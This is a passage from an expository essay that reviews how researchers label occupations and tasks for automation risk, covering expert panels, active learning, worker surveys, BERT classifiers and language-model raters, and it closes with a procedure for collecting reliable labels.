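The model's prediction sometimes seems more reasonable than the expert label. For example, "Care for animals" had a combined label of 4, completely automatable, but the model predicted 2.94. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that some low predictions correct unreasonable expert beliefs, much as Frey and Osborne had argued about waiters. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to confirm which estimate is true, and they leave a comparison with already automated activities to future work.

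### Which cases to label, and who should label them

*The Future of Skills* (Bakhshi, Downing and colleagues, 2017), which Osborne also worked on, dealt with the missing hard cases. At workshops in Boston and London, experts discussed whether demand for an occupation would grow, stay the same or shrink by 2030, then recorded a label and their confidence in it. They started with ten occupations chosen at random. An algorithm then picked ten more, and later another ten, from the occupations where its predictions were least certain.

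This procedure, called active learning, is nearly the opposite of labeling only the clear cases. Experts label the occupations whose labels will improve the model most. But those occupations are no longer a random sample, so the share of each label among them is a poor guide to its share in the economy. After training on the 30 labels, the model was also still uncertain about jobs that employ roughly seven in ten people. Bakhshi and colleagues partly attribute this to using all 120 O*NET ratings, which makes occupations look less alike. They reported the uncertainty as a finding instead of classifying those jobs as a yes or a no.

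Both studies relied on specialists, but the International Labour Organization started with workers. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), 1,640 employed people in Poland gave 52,558 ratings of how far generative AI could automate 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task. A smaller group of international experts then gave their own ratings and discussed them over several rounds, in a Delphi-style process that lets people revise their answers after learning what the others think.

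Asking both groups is a good way to find tasks that only one of them understands. But once people have discussed their answers, those answers are no longer independent, and some people may have deferred to the most confident speaker. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, so researchers should keep the first-round answers.

### 13,199 labeled tasks

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of task labels in *From Occupations to Tasks*. They had five experts label tasks from O*NET and from European and Australian databases for automation over the coming decade. They then trained BERT, a language model that converts sentences into numbers, to predict the labels from the tasks' wording.

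The rarest label made up only a fifth of the set. To balance the three classes, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to paraphrase tasks and gave each paraphrase the same label as the original task.

| Label | Meaning | Tasks labeled | With paraphrases | Predicted among all O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Fully automatable | 4,027 | 8,141 | 6,664 |
| Complementarity | Partly automatable, with a person | 6,567 | 7,980 | 10,678 |
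| Negligibility | Unlikely to be automated | 2,605 | 8,022 | 2,188 |

BERT reached an F1 score (a measure of both precision and recall) of 0.794 out of 1 on the combined data, compared with 0.591 for logistic regression. Xu and colleagues then used the model to classify all 19,530 O*NET tasks. In 244 of 974 occupations, it classified more than half of the tasks as "substitution", so they concluded that 25.1 percent of occupations are at substantial risk of automation.

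These labels improve on the Oxford ones because there are far more of them, they apply to tasks, and they include a category for partial automation. But the description of how the experts assigned them raises doubts. Xu and colleagues do not say what the five experts specialized in or how often they agreed. A label became final if at least four of the five chose it. Even if each expert picked the most suitable label 90 percent of the time, about 8 percent of tasks, or over 1,000, would have no final label. Yet the class sizes add up to exactly the number of tasks that Xu and colleagues say they sampled. Either they had another rule for disputed tasks, or the published numbers leave those tasks out.

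The labels Xu and colleagues used also depend on the hypothesis that technology replaces routine work, and on six bottlenecks to automation, including dexterity, creativity and social interaction. They later report that the tasks their model associates with substitution tend to be routine and that the others match the bottlenecks. They treat this as support for the predictions, but the match was to be expected because the experts had used the same ideas to assign the labels.

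The paraphrases may also have inflated the test score, if Xu and colleagues created them before splitting the data. They don't state the order, but they report that precision rose dramatically when they expanded the data fourfold. They took this as a sign of overfitting, but overfitting normally lowers performance on held-out data, and leakage would produce a sharp rise like this one.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the experts put 18.7 percent of the sampled O*NET tasks under "negligibility", but the model put only 11.2 percent of all O*NET tasks there. If the sample was random, the model labels too few tasks as hard to automate. The study's labels are more detailed than the Oxford group's, but not clearly better founded.

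### Labels written by language models

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to do the labeling. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, an OpenAI-led study in which human annotators and GPT-4 rated O*NET tasks. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It gets half credit if the model would need additional software to achieve this. A high score is not comparable to an Oxford label of 1, because the scores measure potential time savings and a person may still do the rest of the task.

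A typical prompt describes the technology, defines the scale, gives the task and asks for a label with a short reason. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) adds an example for every level and uses a scale of only 0 to 2 because models respond poorly to differences in magnitude. *Who Counts as Exposed?* also gave seven open models news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, and required them to split each task into smaller steps and base the label on the step that takes the most time.

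The instructions given to the models can greatly change the result. Averaged across the seven models, 39.0 million US workers were in occupations with exposure above 0.5 with this additional context, compared with 69.0 million without it. The context did not make the models better at ranking tasks that people use Claude for above tasks they don't.

Researchers usually check model labels against human ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 between three models' exposure scores and the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. *Global Automation Atlas* reports a correlation of 0.75 for the 98 tasks it could compare. But the human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* were annotation workers familiar with GPT, not people who did the jobs. The correlations show that models can reproduce the judgments of such raters, which may be wrong about the work.

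Several studies use more than one model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages ratings from eight, and checks whether the models agree with each other separately from whether they agree with people. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of model matters by giving nine models the same instructions and having them rate 44 kinds of task in 25 British occupational groups. The share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model.

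The models agreed much more closely on the order of jobs, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Henseke and colleagues also measured how well one rating reproduces another's order when only one thing differs between them, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

| What changes | Consistency of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, same model | 0.89–0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's models | 0.84 |
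| Version of Google's models | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.76 |

Rerunning the same model is a weak test of a label's reliability. Labels from a newer version by the same company can differ from the older version's as much as a competitor's do.

The rating scale also matters. Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each of four exposure levels. When they instead used the original *GPTs are GPTs* instructions, which require a single category, the ratings were worse at predicting which workers said they used AI (an AUC of 0.685, compared with 0.725). Those instructions also require a larger time saving, but raising the required saving from 25 to 50 percent by itself hardly changed the ranking, so the loss of detail is the likelier reason. The higher threshold did cut the share of jobs rated above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent.

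### Agreement among models is not accuracy

Henseke and colleagues describe a model's rating as a sum:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all models + that model's own tendency + random error

Averaging several models reduces the last two terms. A single model's ratings had a reliability of 0.75, and the standard formula for averaging nine gives

9 × 0.75 / (1 + 8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.96

Averaging ratings from several models does not reduce an error that the models share. If a task's true exposure is 0.4 and every model tends to rate it 0.15 too high, the average of nine models will be close to 0.55. Adding more models makes the average look more precise, but it stays about 0.15 too high.

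There is good reason to expect a shared error. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably include the research and public debate about which jobs are exposed to AI, including Frey and Osborne's paper and the many articles about it. Models that have learned the same opinions can agree without any of them assessing the task.

Records of what people use AI for are better evidence than ratings, because they come from behavior. *Who Counts as Exposed?* compares its ratings with Anthropic's measure of how people use Claude. But a comparison with usage data can still depend on older labels. A task can score above zero on Anthropic's measure only if *GPTs are GPTs* gave it a score of at least 0.5. If that study wrongly gave a task a 0, the task will score zero on Anthropic's measure too, however often people use Claude for it.

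AI could speed up some tasks only with software that nobody has built yet, and no data can determine how much credit those tasks should get. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5 under different amounts of credit.

| Credit for such tasks | *GPTs are GPTs* | Average of seven models | The same models, weighted to fit Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
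| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer ratings lead to a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores with no credit, but a lower count with full credit. A reader who sees only one row could draw the wrong conclusion about whether estimates of exposure have risen.

### Four models and 31 experts

In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) built an index and compared it with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They had four open language models rate 2,087 work activities for technical capability (0 to 3) and risk, meaning the harm a failure could cause (1 to 5). They then averaged the ratings and used a fixed table to convert each pair into a score. A risk of 5 always gives a score of 0, and a risk of 4 gives at most 0.3.

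Gao and Huang then asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. Eleven of the experts worked in technology and 20 in law, ethics, human resources or management. The researchers deliberately included 34 activities for which the models' risk ratings differed widely, which made the sample a better test than one of easy cases.

The experts and models ranked the activities similarly on technical capability, with a correlation reported as 0.876 in one place in the paper and 0.828 in another. But before the survey, Gao and Huang briefed the risk and management experts on what current AI systems can do. They also instructed the models to reserve the lowest level for activities that involve complex physical interaction, nuanced emotional support or critical moral and legal decisions. If the experts used the same definitions, much of the agreement shows only that both groups could apply them.

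The risk ratings matched less well, with correlations of 0.53 for the managers and 0.57 for the technologists. Where the models disagreed most, their average risk rating was 2.51 and the managers' was 2.86. Gao and Huang still kept the models' scores, arguing that managers rate risk higher because they would be held responsible for a failure. They also argued that the conversion table already penalizes risky activities, so using the higher ratings would count the same risk twice.

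The argument is reasonable if the managers were reacting to liability, but they may have knowledge the models lack about what goes wrong at work. Either way, no answer from the panel changed a score, so the panel tested the index without improving it. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang describe the scores as "calibrated against" the panel and use them as external validation for a new classification of work. Someone who read only that paper could easily think the experts had corrected the labels.

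The results also conflict with those of Xu and colleagues.

| Occupation | Share of tasks fully automatable, Xu and colleagues | Index, Gao and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pile driver operators | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Roof bolters in mines | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Word processors and typists | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The two studies roughly agree about office work but reach opposite conclusions about physical work. Much of this difference comes from their questions. Xu and colleagues asked about any automation over the next decade, while Gao and Huang asked about current AI agents and told the models to treat complex physical work as out of reach. Older measures of exposure to AI also disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, compared several and found that the two most similar shared only 8 percent of their variation. Anyone who trains a model on one of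 these sets of labels is therefore also choosing whether it learns to classify physical jobs such as dishwashing as automatable.

### A procedure for collecting or reusing labels

None of these studies avoids every problem, but together they suggest a practical procedure.

1. Fix the question and the date. Specify the technology, whether it must do all of the task, how much employers may reorganize the work, and whether the label is about today or a named year. With language models, record the version and the full prompt. Researchers who reuse labels should keep this information with them. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the *GPTs are GPTs* scores describe the language models of early 2023, and that people who reuse them often leave out the limits stated in the original paper. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the same classes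 but updates their definitions for current systems, which is safer than reusing old scores.

2. Keep every rater's answer, including "unsure", along with the rater's confidence and background. Others can then combine the answers in a different way, or check whether people who have done the job disagree with the technologists. Once researchers publish only the combined label, nobody can do this.

3. Include disputed cases. Start with a random sample of occupations or tasks, and set part of it aside to test the model and estimate how common each label is. After that, active learning can choose the cases that would be most informative. This is more useful than paraphrasing or duplicating the labels already collected.

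4. Report agreement from before any discussion, separately for each kind of work. Give Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, and show how often each rater said yes. For language models, compare different companies and versions as well as repeated runs.

5. Hold out whole occupational families when testing a model. Keep all the tasks of an occupation on the same side of the split, and create any paraphrases afterward, from the training tasks only.

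6. Name an outcome that could prove the labels wrong, and do so before collecting them. O*NET's measure of how automated a job already is may seem an obvious choice, but Epoch AI describes a study in which it stayed flat or even fell over time after adjusting for other factors, possibly because workers had changed their idea of what counts as automated. A direct trial is better. For dishwashers, researchers could give the best available machines a week in an ordinary restaurant kitchen, with nobody else scraping, stacking or putting away the dishes. If the machines can't manage it, a label of 1 for current technology is wrong. For a label about 2035, they would repeat the trial in 2035.
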